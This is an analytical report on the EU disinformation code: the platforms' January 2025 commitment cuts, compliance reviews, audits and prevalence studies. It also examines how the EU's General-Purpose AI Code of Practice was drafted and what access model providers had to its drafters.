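Signatories made the January 2025 cuts as part of the code's conversion. Under the code's revised preamble, a signatory that wanted to change its commitments before the conversion had to bring a draft to the task-force with its conversion request. After the task-force discussed the draft, the signatory submitted its new list, which took effect immediately. The Commission and the Board for Digital Services then assessed the code using these new lists.

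Both bodies endorsed the conversion on 13 February 2025, about three weeks after the Commission published the reduced commitments. Hermanns notes that they asked the signatories to do more work on the rapid response system for elections and crises, and on the indicators of the code's overall effect. X was not among the 42 signatories (The Star, *Facebook, TikTok harden EU commitment to tackle disinformation*, 2025). The change took effect only on 1 July 2025, at the signatories' request, so auditors could not check the commitments for any earlier period.

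The text barely changed when the code was converted, according to *The Code*, on the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's website, though sources disagree about its length. The 2022 version had 44 commitments, the last a promise by very large platforms to pay for independent audits. The converted version ends at Commitment 43 but has the same number of measures. The drafters probably removed the audit promise because Article 37 of the DSA already requires the audits.

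The conversion also left signatories free to leave the code just by giving notice. Cancelling a single commitment is harder on paper than leaving altogether, because the signatory must share a draft with the task-force, discuss it and explain the change in writing.

A platform that stays but drops commitments may lose some legal benefit. According to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), "full adherence" may count as an appropriate way to reduce risk. The code's preamble similarly refers to signing up to all commitments "relevant and pertinent" to a service. A platform that dropped fact-checking could claim full adherence only if it persuaded the Commission that fact-checking was irrelevant to its service.

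### What the platforms dropped in January 2025

The Commission published the new subscription documents on 22 January 2025. Democracy Reporting International compared them with those from 2022 for eleven services belonging to Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. It counted 132 items that a service could subscribe to, comprising the 128 measures and four commitments that have no measures. The average service subscribed to about 77 of these in 2022 and about 53 in 2025, a fall of 31%.

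| Service | 2022 | 2025 | Notable cuts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | Outside audits of its advertising reports; yearly reporting |
| Bing Search | 75 | 33 | All fact-checking; most measures on manipulative behaviour |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | All fact-checking; media literacy; safe design |
| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | All political advertising |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | All political advertising; using fact-checkers' work |
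| YouTube | 77 | 58 | All fact-checking |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | All fact-checking |
| Instagram | 113 | 96 | The shared collection of fact-checks |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | The shared collection of fact-checks |
| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 | Few changes |
| Messenger | 34 | 31 | Few changes |

The 31% figure understates how much the platforms gave up on disinformation itself. Many of the 132 items concern running the code, such as attending the task-force, maintaining its website and filing reports, and platforms kept most of those. Excluding the three chapters that cover these tasks, the average number of items per service in Democracy Reporting International's data fell from 44.5 to 24.8, or by 44%. More than half of the items an average service still promised in 2025 were administrative.

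Counting measures is a limited guide, because a measure to explore technical solutions counts the same as one to use fact-checks in every EU language. But the chapters that lost the most subscriptions were substantial ones. Average subscriptions fell by 64% for fact-checking, 55% for political advertising and 52% for support to researchers.

Google said the fact-checking commitments were not "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for YouTube and Search, and that its existing measures were enough. It mentioned other tools that help users judge accuracy but did not name them in the document. LinkedIn argued that fact-checking as the code describes it was "not proportionate" to its risk profile (Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice*).

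LinkedIn's argument looks weak next to its own risk assessment of August 2024. Democracy Reporting International points out that the company rated election misinformation as likely and its severity as critical. The company also listed work with outside fact-checkers among its safeguards. LinkedIn dropped the whole chapter, though it could have proposed a smaller commitment on the fair ground that a professional network can consult fact-checkers about elections without paying for agreements that cover every member state.

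TikTok and Meta attached conditions to their fact-checking commitments. TikTok promised to fund fact-checkers fairly and give them information if similar services did the same, but it dropped its promise to use their work on its platform. Meta kept nearly all its fact-checking measures for Facebook and Instagram, but warned that it would keep reviewing whether they should apply. Two weeks earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and move to "community notes", corrections that users write and rate. If Meta brings that system to Europe and drops the code's fact-checking chapter, TikTok's condition will no longer be met.

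Google, Microsoft and TikTok said they dropped the political advertising chapter because they ban such advertising. Much of the chapter has no purpose on a service without political advertisements, but a company still has to decide which advertisements are political in order to ban them. Democracy Reporting International had also found political actors getting around TikTok's ban during Romania's elections. TikTok said it would try to keep publishing enforcement figures.

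All the platforms also dropped Commitment 27, under which they would develop and fund an independent body to vet researchers who wanted access to data. The preamble describes this commitment as an addition to the DSA's own rules on researchers' access, but the platforms may have considered it redundant because of those rules.

A platform that drops a commitment no longer has to publish the figures required under it. Democracy Reporting International notes that reports under the code had been the only source for how many researchers applied for public data under the DSA and how many the platforms turned down. Those figures fall under a different commitment from Commitment 27, which covers the vetting body, so the loss of Commitment 27 did not end them. But a platform could stop publishing them by unsubscribing from that other commitment too.

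### Did legal weight drive the cuts?

The firms may have dropped commitments in January because auditors would soon check them. The timing supports this explanation, since they revised their lists as part of the conversion. Some of their stated reasons support it too. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped media literacy and safe design, complaining that such terms were too vague. Google called its existing measures "reasonable, proportionate, and effective", which is the wording of Article 35 of the DSA, so its lawyers evidently had that law in mind.

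One difficulty with this explanation is that the 2022 text already declared the conversion as an aim. That June the Commission even posted that companies failing to comply with the code faced fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, as the House Judiciary Committee points out. This was misleading, because only a breach of the DSA itself can lead to such a fine. The firms still accepted far more commitments in 2022, perhaps because the first audit was years away.

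Democracy Reporting International considers the fear of audits a weak excuse, because the code is more specific than the DSA and therefore easier to audit. This is persuasive for media literacy, where the code asks platforms for figures such as how often users saw a media literacy tool, and the preamble lets each platform supply the benchmarks that its auditor will use. Mündges told Jahangir that the DSA leaves platforms a good deal of "wiggle room" on media literacy. For fact-checking, the code's precision gives a cautious company a reason not to commit, because an auditor can easily establish that a platform has no fact-checking agreement covering Slovenia.

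Another explanation is that platforms dropped commitments they had never carried out, or no longer wanted for political reasons. The evidence for the first claim is better. In December 2024 the European Fact-Checking Standards Network concluded that most platforms had failed to show that they were carrying out the fact-checking chapter effectively. The vetting body that every platform abandoned was still being set up. Dropping such commitments changed the documents more than the services. This explanation is compatible with the fear of audits, because an audit would expose unkept commitments. Most plausibly, the firms cut when they did in January 2025 because audits were approaching, and they dropped many of the commitments because they had complied with them poorly.

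Politics explains less of the pattern. The cuts came as a new US administration took office and attacked EU rules on online content, and Meta's reservation refers directly to Zuckerberg's announcement. But Meta cut the least, even though it had broken with fact-checking most publicly, and Microsoft cut the most without having made a comparable announcement. The signatories had also asked for the conversion in October 2024, before the US election. Political change may have made the cuts less embarrassing without being their main cause.

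Twitter, by contrast, left two years before any audit under the code, and after it had already failed to report properly. Legal caution may have played a part, since the company was about to come under the DSA, but leaving did not reduce its duties under that law. It is more likely that Twitter left because its new owner did not want the commitments, and Jourová also gave weight to the change of management.

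### Membership up to December 2026

X remains the only very large platform known to have left the code entirely. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok all filed reports for the second half of 2025, the first since the code's conversion, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). In October 2026 QuotaClimat, a French group that monitors climate coverage, joined at the Commission's invitation. Torrente (2026), in *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*, still describes the large platforms as members. She adds that for many civil society organisations the code is the only way to deal with those platforms directly. Those organisations lost that access to X when it left, and the DSA does not oblige X to restore it.

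## Did platforms do what the disinformation code asked?

Large platforms have mostly filed the reports the disinformation code requires, but those reports rarely contain enough information to show whether the companies kept their commitments. Outside reviewers found good evidence of compliance on a few commitments and patchy or poor evidence on the rest. No study has shown that the code reduced disinformation. In October 2025, researchers found that false and misleading posts were about as common on most platforms as in the spring, and more common on TikTok and YouTube. The first independent audits to cover the code's commitments were still coming out in December 2026.

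### Official reviews of the 2018 code

In 2020 ERGA, then the EU's group of media regulators, reported on its monitoring of the 2018 code. The regulators credited platforms with new policies but couldn't verify many of the companies' claims because they had too little data for individual countries. They recommended moving to co-regulation. In September 2020 the Commission found that platforms applied the code unevenly across services and member states, and it attributed part of the problem to self-regulation. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending and policies, concluded in 2021 that the code had fallen short of its goal of holding platforms accountable.

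None of these reviews measured how much disinformation users saw, so they can't show whether the 2018 code produced the "measurable reduction" the Commission wanted.

### How well platforms reported in 2024

The common reporting template of 2022 made closer checks possible. In a 2024 article in *Internet Policy Review*, Stephan Mündges and Kirsty Park found that platforms' reports under the new code were incomplete. *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025), a broader evaluation for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), examined how Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok had handled eight commitments in the first half of 2024. These covered media literacy, tools that help users spot disinformation, support for researchers and work with fact-checkers.

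Two reviewers scored each service's report on a fixed grid and checked its claims against outside sources where they could. Separately, 91 experts from 25 countries answered a survey about how well the measures worked in practice.

| Company | Reviewers' ratings on eight commitments | Experts on help for users | Experts on fact-checking | Experts on research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 2 high, 4 partial, 2 low | Good | Good | Good |
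| Meta | 6 partial, 2 low | Mixed | Good | Excellent |
| TikTok | 2 high, 6 partial | Fair | Very poor | Poor |
| Microsoft | 8 low | Poor | Poor | Very poor |

The reviewers' "compliance" ratings mostly measure how complete and verifiable a company's report was. A platform could do useful work but score low because it described that work badly. TikTok, by contrast, earned a high rating for data access because it documented its application process and published uptake figures for each member state, yet the experts rated its support for research as poor. Botan and Meyer note that its application procedure was complex. Meta did not disclose how many researchers in each country used its data, but the experts rated its support as excellent.

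The survey is weaker evidence than the number of experts suggests, because all of them were affiliated with EDMO or collaborated with it. Its grades also don't quite match the authors' summary, which calls the platforms' efforts "very limited" even though Google received "good" in every area. Botan and Meyer advise readers to consider the particular risks of Microsoft's Bing and LinkedIn. LinkedIn made much the same argument when it dropped fact-checking.

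Google received high ratings on two of the three fact-checking commitments in the study. Botan and Meyer credited it with information panels, experiments testing whether the panels worked, and money for fact-checking through the European Media and Information Fund. Six months after the period they studied, Google dropped the fact-checking chapter for Search and YouTube. Poor compliance therefore explains Google's cuts less convincingly than Microsoft's, unless Google's report overstated what it did.

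### The first reports under the Digital Services Act

The platforms' reports for July to December 2025 cover the first period in which their commitments could be audited. The European Commission announced the reports on 24 March 2026 and described what they covered, including elections and the war in Ukraine, but did not grade them.

Meta's report shows how difficult the figures are to use. Its summary says Meta removed more than 11 million advertisements from Facebook and Instagram, over 6 million of them for violating its misinformation policy. The detailed table lists only a little over 250,000 removals for harmful health misinformation, inauthentic behaviour, or interference with voting or a census. Both figures may be correct, because the categories are worded differently, but a reader could take either as the number of misleading advertisements Meta removed.

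Some of the national figures look plainly wrong. For Germany, the table lists over 23,000 removals in the narrower category but only "over 21,000" removals of any kind. For Estonia, the corresponding figures are 2,700 and 700. Iceland, with fewer than half a million people, is listed with about 16 times Germany's total. Meta may have matched some totals with the wrong countries. It updated this part of the report in June 2026, and either introduced the odd figures then or left them uncorrected.

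Even accurate removal figures are a poor guide to success, because removals can rise while the problem grows. Meta acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, but its estimate of fake accounts also rose, from about 4% to about 5% of daily users.

TikTok said it removed more than 98% of the videos that violated its integrity and authenticity policies before anyone reported them. The figure is worldwide, so it doesn't show what happened in the EU, let alone in Slovakia. It presumably also covers only violations that TikTok knew about, so a false video that neither users nor TikTok's systems noticed would not lower it.

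The reports also reflect how little some companies had agreed to do. Under Commitment 1, signatories promise to stop disinformation from earning advertising money. Meta accepted only two of the six measures for Facebook and Instagram, one on advertisers' control over where their ads appear and one on outside audits. It therefore entered "N/A" in the template's fields for enforcement figures and for an estimate of the advertising money it kept from disinformation. LinkedIn's *Report March 2026* (2026) covers only the measure on advertisers' controls and lists no new steps under this commitment. Meta listed none either, although it planned to extend its reports to advertisers.

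These reports do contain useful evidence of action. For example, a year after announcing the end of its American fact-checking programme, Meta still described independent fact-checkers in the EU as partners. It also said that it prohibits advertisements containing content they have rated as false. But outsiders can't easily check how consistently Meta applies this rule, because the company holds the records.

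### The first audits of the commitments

Auditors should be able to answer some of these questions, since the DSA entitles them to see data that the public can't. The DSA audits of 2024 and 2025 came too early to cover the disinformation code. Google's second audit, for instance, covered the year to 31 May 2025, and the commitments became auditable a month later. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, in Compact, places the code in the third audit cycle, which covers 2025–2026.

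Companies began publishing those audits in late 2026. Some of the documents had not appeared by 1 December, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), so it is too early for a full count of how auditors judged the disinformation commitments.

The EU code on hate speech joined the DSA framework a few months earlier, and its first audits were uneven. Five of its seven very large platform signatories included the results in their 2025 audit reports, according to Compact. TikTok had not yet included the commitments, and X, also a signatory, did not report on them one by one. If auditors treat the disinformation code similarly, the public may not get an audit opinion on each commitment.

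Most audit opinions so far have been favourable. KPMG (2026), which itself audits platforms, found that 79% of second-cycle opinions across all DSA duties were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative. These figures could reflect better compliance or undemanding tests. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) supports the explanation that tests were undemanding, at least for the first cycle, when auditors mostly checked procedures. Only FTI Consulting, which audited X, gave negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

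X then changed its auditor, while other platforms kept theirs. The change may have been unrelated to the audit opinions, but a platform that hires and pays its auditor can replace one it finds too strict. Strict auditors still find clients, though. In 2026, for example, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row and rejected the company's argument against checking every visitor's age.

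A favorable audit will also mean less for a company that made fewer commitments. LinkedIn reports only on the commitments in its January 2025 subscription document, which left out fact-checking, so its auditor has no fact-checking commitment to examine. Scott and Jahangir point out that the audits also don't establish whether users are safe. Evidence on how much disinformation people see has to come from studies that sample posts.

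### How researchers estimate the amount of disinformation

In its 2023 pilot of the code's structural indicators, TrustLab searched for terms associated with disinformation and measured what share of the results was false or misleading. That share indicates how easily people can find such content by searching, not how often they see it in their feeds.

A consortium led by Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, later tried to measure exposure. It published its first round, *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025), in September 2025, using data from that spring. The second round, *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), covers October 2025. The researchers worked in four steps:

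1. Fact-checkers chose about 100 search terms in each of four languages, on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half were neutral, such as "migrants". The others were ambiguous or typical of misleading claims, such as "climate scam".
2. The team collected about 3.3 million posts from France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, and used a language model to discard irrelevant ones.
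3. It drew 500 posts at random for each platform in each country. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000.
4. Professional fact-checkers classified each post.

The code defines disinformation partly by the intent to deceive people or make money. A fact-checker usually can't tell intent from a single post, so Science Feedback counted all false or misleading content that may cause public harm, including honest mistakes.

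| Platform | False or misleading, October 2025 | Including abusive and borderline posts | Change since spring 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok | 25% | 43% | Up from 20% |
| Facebook | 15% | 34% | Broadly stable |
| YouTube | 12% | 27% | Up from 8.5% |
| X | 11% | 32% | Broadly stable |
| Instagram | 8% | 16% | Broadly stable |
| LinkedIn | 1% | 4% | Still the lowest |

All these figures are approximate. "Borderline" posts reinforce a disinformation narrative without making an outright false claim, so the wider measure depends more on judgement.

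TikTok's 25% applies only to widely viewed posts on five contentious subjects, which the team found partly by searching for terms that misleading posts tend to use, so it does not measure how much of everything on TikTok is false. The percentages are more useful for comparing platforms, although the team had to collect the data in different ways. LinkedIn supplied a random sample, TikTok and YouTube gave access through their programming interfaces, and for the others the researchers used search functions and outside tools.

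The increases on TikTok and YouTube are probably too large to be sampling error. If the 2,000 posts per platform behave like a simple random sample, chance would usually shift a figure near 25% by about two percentage points at most. But these are also the two platforms whose data access changed between the rounds, so some of the apparent rise may come from the new source of data. PPC Land's *TikTok leads platforms in misinformation exposure, new EU study reveals* reports that TikTok granted access too late for the first round and that YouTube hadn't answered.

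Science Feedback argues that the two rounds are consistent enough to show lasting features of the platforms. This is convincing for the broad ranking, with TikTok at the top and LinkedIn at the bottom, but less convincing as a claim about every indicator. On X, accounts that repeatedly posted misinformation received about four times as much engagement per post as credible accounts of similar size in the first round, and about ten times as much in the second. The increase could reflect a real change on X or an unstable measure.

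The consortium has ties to the industry it studies. The European Media and Information Fund, which Google supports, paid for the project. Science Feedback and three other members are fact-checking organisations, and fact-checkers want platforms to pay for their work. These interests could bias the findings in different directions. Researchers at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya reviewed the protocols and statistics, which gives some protection against either bias.

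### Testing two of the platforms' promises

The same study provides evidence on the promise to stop funding disinformation. On YouTube, 81% of the low-credibility channels that were eligible to earn money appeared to do so, compared with 90% of high-credibility ones. On Facebook, the figures were 22% and 51%. Facebook therefore seems to distinguish between reliable and unreliable accounts much more than YouTube does, though neither has cut off the unreliable ones. Science Feedback had to estimate these figures because no platform shared its payment records.

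The researchers also examined labels on AI-generated content, which made up 24% of the false or misleading posts they found on TikTok and 19% on YouTube. Across all the platforms, only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation carried a visible label. In its 2026 risk assessment, TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that it was unclear whether this covered all such videos on the platform. Because the number of videos that should have had a label is unknown, TikTok's count does not give a success rate comparable to Science Feedback's percentage, which is based on a sample of posts that should have had one.

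### Signatories compared with X

X left the code in 2023. In the October 2025 sample, false or misleading posts were less common on X than on TikTok or Facebook, about as common as on YouTube, and more common than on Instagram or LinkedIn. Comparing X with the platforms that stayed gives no sign that joining the code makes a large difference to how much misinformation people see.

X does look worse in other respects. Low-credibility accounts there gained followers about 3.5 times as fast as credible ones, while most platforms showed no significant difference. Low-credibility accounts on X also received about ten times as much engagement as credible ones, though the ratio was slightly higher, at about 11, on YouTube, which belongs to a signatory. In TrustLab's 2023 pilot, misleading posts drew more engagement relative to other content on X than on any other platform studied, but total engagement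 with them was higher on TikTok, YouTube and Facebook.

Better reporting under the code was not associated with less misinformation. TikTok received no low ratings from Botan and Meyer's reviewers, but it had the highest share of false or misleading posts in both of Science Feedback's rounds. Microsoft received only low ratings, but its platform LinkedIn had the smallest share. The studies cover different periods, and the most likely reason for the contrast is that people use LinkedIn to talk about work. It would be a mistake to attribute either LinkedIn's 1% share or TikTok's 25% to the code.

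### Why nobody can isolate the code's effect

To measure the code's effect, researchers would need to know how much disinformation Europeans would have seen without it. Comparing the signatories with X, which left the code, wouldn't show this, because X has different users from TikTok or LinkedIn, took part in the code's first years, and must still reduce systemic risks under the DSA. The DSA's duties also took effect while the signatories were carrying out the 2022 version, so even a clear improvement could have come from the law rather than the code.

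Researchers also lack a usable baseline. Science Feedback took its first measurements in spring 2025, almost seven years after the first code and a few months after the platforms cut their commitments, so researchers can't compare YouTube's figures from before and after it gave up fact-checking. TrustLab's earlier results can't serve as the baseline because they describe what people find in searches, and a decline from one study to the next might reflect only the change of method.

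The causes of disinformation also kept changing. Cheap AI-generated video barely existed when the signatories agreed the 2022 text, and it could have increased misinformation by more than the code reduced it. A rise in the total would therefore be equally consistent with a code that worked and one that had no effect.

More data from the platforms would help. Science Feedback used the DSA's rules on researchers' access to ask all six for 200,000 random posts in each language, but only LinkedIn supplied them. Meta did not respond. X refused the first request in January 2025, saying the project did not meet Article 34's requirements. That objection is hard to accept, because Article 34 expressly covers harm to civic discourse and elections. PPC Land reports that the researchers appealed and had received no reply by September.

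The Commission has responded to criticism of the code mainly by changing the framework around it. After the 2020 reviews, it issued the guidance that led to the 2022 text, and it now presents the code as a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for companies that comply with it. The Commission and the Board for Digital Services have also promised to evaluate whether the code achieves its objectives, according to EUbusiness. Science Feedback wants regulators to use its indicators in that evaluation, but it has so far completed only two rounds of measurement, about six months apart, and the project had funding for only 18 months.

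## Who drafted the AI code, and what access did model providers have?

Thirteen outside experts wrote the AI code, whereas the platforms had drafted the disinformation code themselves. Model providers still had more direct access to the drafters than anyone else. The AI Office planned this from the start and held separate workshops where providers met the experts, the first before a draft existed. Two critics also allege that a few American companies saw a late version of the text that other participants did not see, but they published no evidence.

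### How the AI Office organised the drafting

The Commission may at first have considered something closer to the disinformation code. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Will European Commission let AI providers write their own rules?* mentions reports of a plan for providers to draft the text with a consulting firm, which worried campaign groups. Under the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (30 July 2024), independent experts would instead chair four working groups and write the drafts, and everyone else would comment on them.

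An independent academic took part in the 2022 rewriting of the disinformation code, and an opinion article in Euronews (2024) cited this to argue that the AI Office had used that code as its blueprint. But the academic mediated between signatories who wrote their own text, and so had a much smaller role than a drafter would.

Applicants had until 25 August to sign up for the plenary, the body of all participants. Model providers qualified if they offered a model in the EU or were taking genuine steps towards doing so. Civil society organisations needed a physical presence or establishment in the EU and had to show that they represented a wider group. Academics and other independent experts could join from anywhere if they had relevant expertise.

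Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September, according to Commission notices reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024). By then the AI Office had also received almost 430 submissions to a public consultation.

The chairs produced three public drafts, in mid-November 2024, on 19 December and on 11 March 2025. The timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows how a drafting round worked. The AI Office opened a survey for written comments when the second draft came out. The working groups met in the week of 13 January, and a week later the chairs held workshops with providers and met a subgroup of the member states' AI Board. A plenary on 27 January summed up the round, and the chairs then rewrote the text. The AI Office planned to present a final version in April 2025, but it appeared on 10 July.

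### The 13 chairs and vice-chairs

The first working group covered transparency and copyright, which each became a chapter of the final code. The other three groups worked on what became the Safety and Security chapter.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, human-centred AI (ELLIS Alicante); Alexander Peukert, copyright law (Goethe University Frankfurt) | Rishi Bommasani, social effects of AI models (Stanford); Céline Castets-Renard, technology law (University of Ottawa) |
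| 2. Identifying and assessing risks | Matthias Samwald, AI in science and medicine (Medical University of Vienna) | Marta Ziosi, standards for advanced AI (Oxford); Alexander Zacherl, systems design (independent) |
| 3. Technical measures against risks | Yoshua Bengio, deep learning (Université de Montréal and Mila) | Daniel Privitera, AI policy (KIRA Center, Berlin); Nitarshan Rajkumar, AI research (Cambridge) |
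| 4. Companies' internal risk management | Marietje Schaake, technology policy (Stanford) | Markus Anderljung, AI regulation (Center for a New American Security); Anka Reuel, technical AI governance (Stanford) |

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, was the best known. Schaake had spent ten years in the European Parliament, and Rajkumar had co-founded the British government's AI Safety Institute.

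The AI Office picked the chairs from volunteers. It looked for expertise, independence and the ability to run a large discussion, and wanted a mix of countries and genders. A few days before the opening session, three members of the European Parliament questioned how the Commission was choosing the chairs (Bertuzzi, 2024, *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs*). They were concerned about timing and international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The Commission presented the list on 30 September, the day the process began.

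The conflict-of-interest rule required chairs to have "no financial interest or other interest" that could affect their independence, impartiality or objectivity. Candidates declared their direct and indirect interests when they applied, and the AI Office said it "might" publish the declarations of those it appointed. The call set no waiting period for people who had worked at an AI company. Zacherl, for instance, had once worked at Google's DeepMind. Nothing suggests that this influenced the code, and experience inside an AI lab is useful when writing rules for testing models.

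The European Commission (2025) set a more specific independence rule for the AI Act's scientific panel, which advises on enforcement, than the one that applied to the chairs. Candidates for the panel had to show that they were independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, both when they applied and throughout their term. The chairs' rule was broad enough to cover ties to these providers too, but it left more to the AI Office's judgement.

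Some in industry suspected the opposite bias. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and warns of overly prescriptive rules. That description fits Privitera, who runs a non-profit, better than it fits a copyright professor. Still, several of the experts had built careers on the risks of advanced AI, so a company could reasonably expect them to take those risks seriously.

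### Who could overrule the chairs

Under the call, the chairs' main task was to "synthesise" what participants submitted. They also had to make choices, because no synthesis can satisfy both a publisher who wants a list of every book used in training and a company that wants to keep its data secret. The final code was to reflect submissions "as far as possible", provided it still implemented the law convincingly. The chairs could therefore reject even a popular comment if they thought it would weaken the code too much.

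Participants were supposed to look for common ground, but the call gave them no vote. Providers could only argue against a sentence they opposed and, at the closing plenary, say whether they expected to use the code. They could not block the sentence, unlike signatories of the disinformation code, who can do so when that code's task-force decides by consensus.

The AI Office had much more power over the chairs. It appointed them, oversaw the drafting, worked with them "to ensure consistency" and would help judge whether the finished code was adequate. The call had no rule on whether the AI Office could change a chair's wording during the drafting. Chairs who wanted their work to be used had to write something the Commission would accept. A company that failed to persuade a chair therefore had good reason to try persuading the Commission or a member state.

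Google met the Commission privately in January 2025, and Google and Microsoft sent member states confidential papers about drafts of the code, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Campaigners and authors also wrote to the Commission, but they had fewer people to do it.

### Access for providers and for civil society

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, published that report with the German group LobbyControl in April 2025. It is the most detailed account of how the process felt to participants, but it is also a campaign document, and some of its claims rest on unnamed insiders. Its central claim, that providers had their own channel, doesn't depend on those insiders, because the AI Office announced the channel in its call.

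| Channel | Model providers | Civil society organisations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public consultation | Open | Open |
| Meeting the chairs before the first draft | A dedicated workshop on 23 October 2024 | The opening session, with nearly 1,000 people |
| Written comments on the three drafts | Open | Open |
| Working groups and plenaries | Open | Open |
| Separate workshops with the chairs | Four rounds by the end of March 2025 | One workshop, after the third draft |

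The October workshop probably mattered more than its place in the table suggests, because a text is easier to influence before it is written. The chairs led the discussion with questions that could draw on the companies' consultation responses, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). The Commission's notice on the first draft, reposted by theinternetofthings.eu as *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, lists two sources for the text, the public consultation and this workshop. Civil society had contributed to the consultation but had no comparable discussion with the chairs until the third draft was out.

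The shared meetings were large and tightly controlled. Participants submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online tool, and others upvoted them. The AI Office usually took the ten most popular, although Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said there was no chat function, only emojis for reacting to a speaker. People could apply for a speaking slot, but the deadline sometimes passed before they had seen the document under discussion.

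These limits presumably also applied to companies in the same meetings. They hurt civil society groups more because those groups had no other regular way to talk to the chairs. A company whose question got too few votes on Slido could raise it at the next provider workshop.

Van der Geest said that when civil society organisations finally got a workshop, they learned there that only minor changes were still possible. Some participants couldn't find their allies. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants but did not receive one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards. The council endorsed the report's findings in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), but this is not independent confirmation, because two of its representatives were among the people interviewed.

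### The missing minutes

In the July call, the AI Office promised to address the imbalance by writing minutes of the provider workshops and giving them to every participant. The European Commission (2024) repeated the promise in a shorter notice and again when announcing the first workshop. The minutes would be "high-level", and the discussions followed the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Even so, a charity could have learned from a summary that companies considered some test impossible, and then found an engineer who disagreed.

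Corporate Europe Observatory's unnamed sources said that participants never received these minutes. The Commission does hold some. In a document request published on AsktheEU, the researcher Mateus Carvalho lists the files that officials told him about in February 2026, including five sets of workshop minutes. If the sources are right, the AI Office wrote the minutes but failed to share them in time to help participants.

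### The Commission's denial and the industry's complaint

The Commission rejected the campaigners' account. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels", according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The claim about channels is wrong if it covers the whole process, because the AI Office invited only providers to the provider workshops. Regnier may have meant the plenary, the working groups and the written comments, which were open to all.

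The Commission had a better defence in Article 56 of the AI Act, which gives civil society only a supporting role in drawing up a code. The AI Office included civil society, though the Act did not oblige it to, and gave providers direct access. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that this arrangement "could be seen as a compromise".

Google, by contrast, complained in its January meeting with the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. The Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* made a similar case, putting developers at 4% of participants and arguing that they know the technology best and are the ones who must apply the code. It appeared on a blog run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association whose members include Google.

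The 4% figure is plausible. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that 15 American companies made up nearly half of the firms on the provider workshops' reported invitation list, which implies a little over 30 firms, while the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations. But headcount matters less because participants did not vote, and a few dozen companies with their own workshops can easily have more influence than several hundred organisations that share a question queue.

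The industry's complaint about time is stronger. Participants had ten days to comment on the first draft, instead of the two weeks promised in the call, and had to study the second over Christmas. CCIA doubted on its blog that the experts could take account of hundreds of responses so quickly. Carvalho's list includes about 354 responses to the first draft alone. The chairs, who were unpaid and most of whom had other jobs, had roughly three weeks to digest them and publish the next version.

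The rushed schedule hurt everyone, but especially civil society groups, which often relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. The overloaded chairs may also have learned more from an hour's conversation than from the 300th written comment, which would have made the workshops more valuable. Despite its access, the industry was unhappy with the result. On the day the final code appeared, CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) called it a disproportionate burden.

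### Did some companies see the final text early?

Participants had until 30 March 2025 to comment on the third draft. The chairs then worked in private until they next presented to all participants, at an online plenary on 3 July. In a letter the following day, the European Writers' Council (2025) and other organisations said that participants heard about the "key changes" at the plenary. The Commission published the code a week after the plenary.

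*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that during those three months the Commission held bilateral meetings with a small number of leading American companies and gave them exclusive access to the latest version. If so, this was a more serious advantage than the workshops gave them, because nobody else could object to a change they asked for until it was almost final. In the earlier rounds, campaigners could read the same draft as Google and respond to it.

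Paul Nemitz had been a senior Commission official until that year, and Amin Oueslati worked on the AI Act at The Future Society, a non-profit, so both were well placed to hear about such meetings. But their opinion article does not name the companies, give dates or cite a document for the claim. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an academic paper, says that industry participation shaped the code "to a significant extent" and cites their article, but the citation adds no independent evidence about the meetings. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, also objected to a "closed-doors process conducted with industry", which could refer to the provider workshops as easily as to later meetings.

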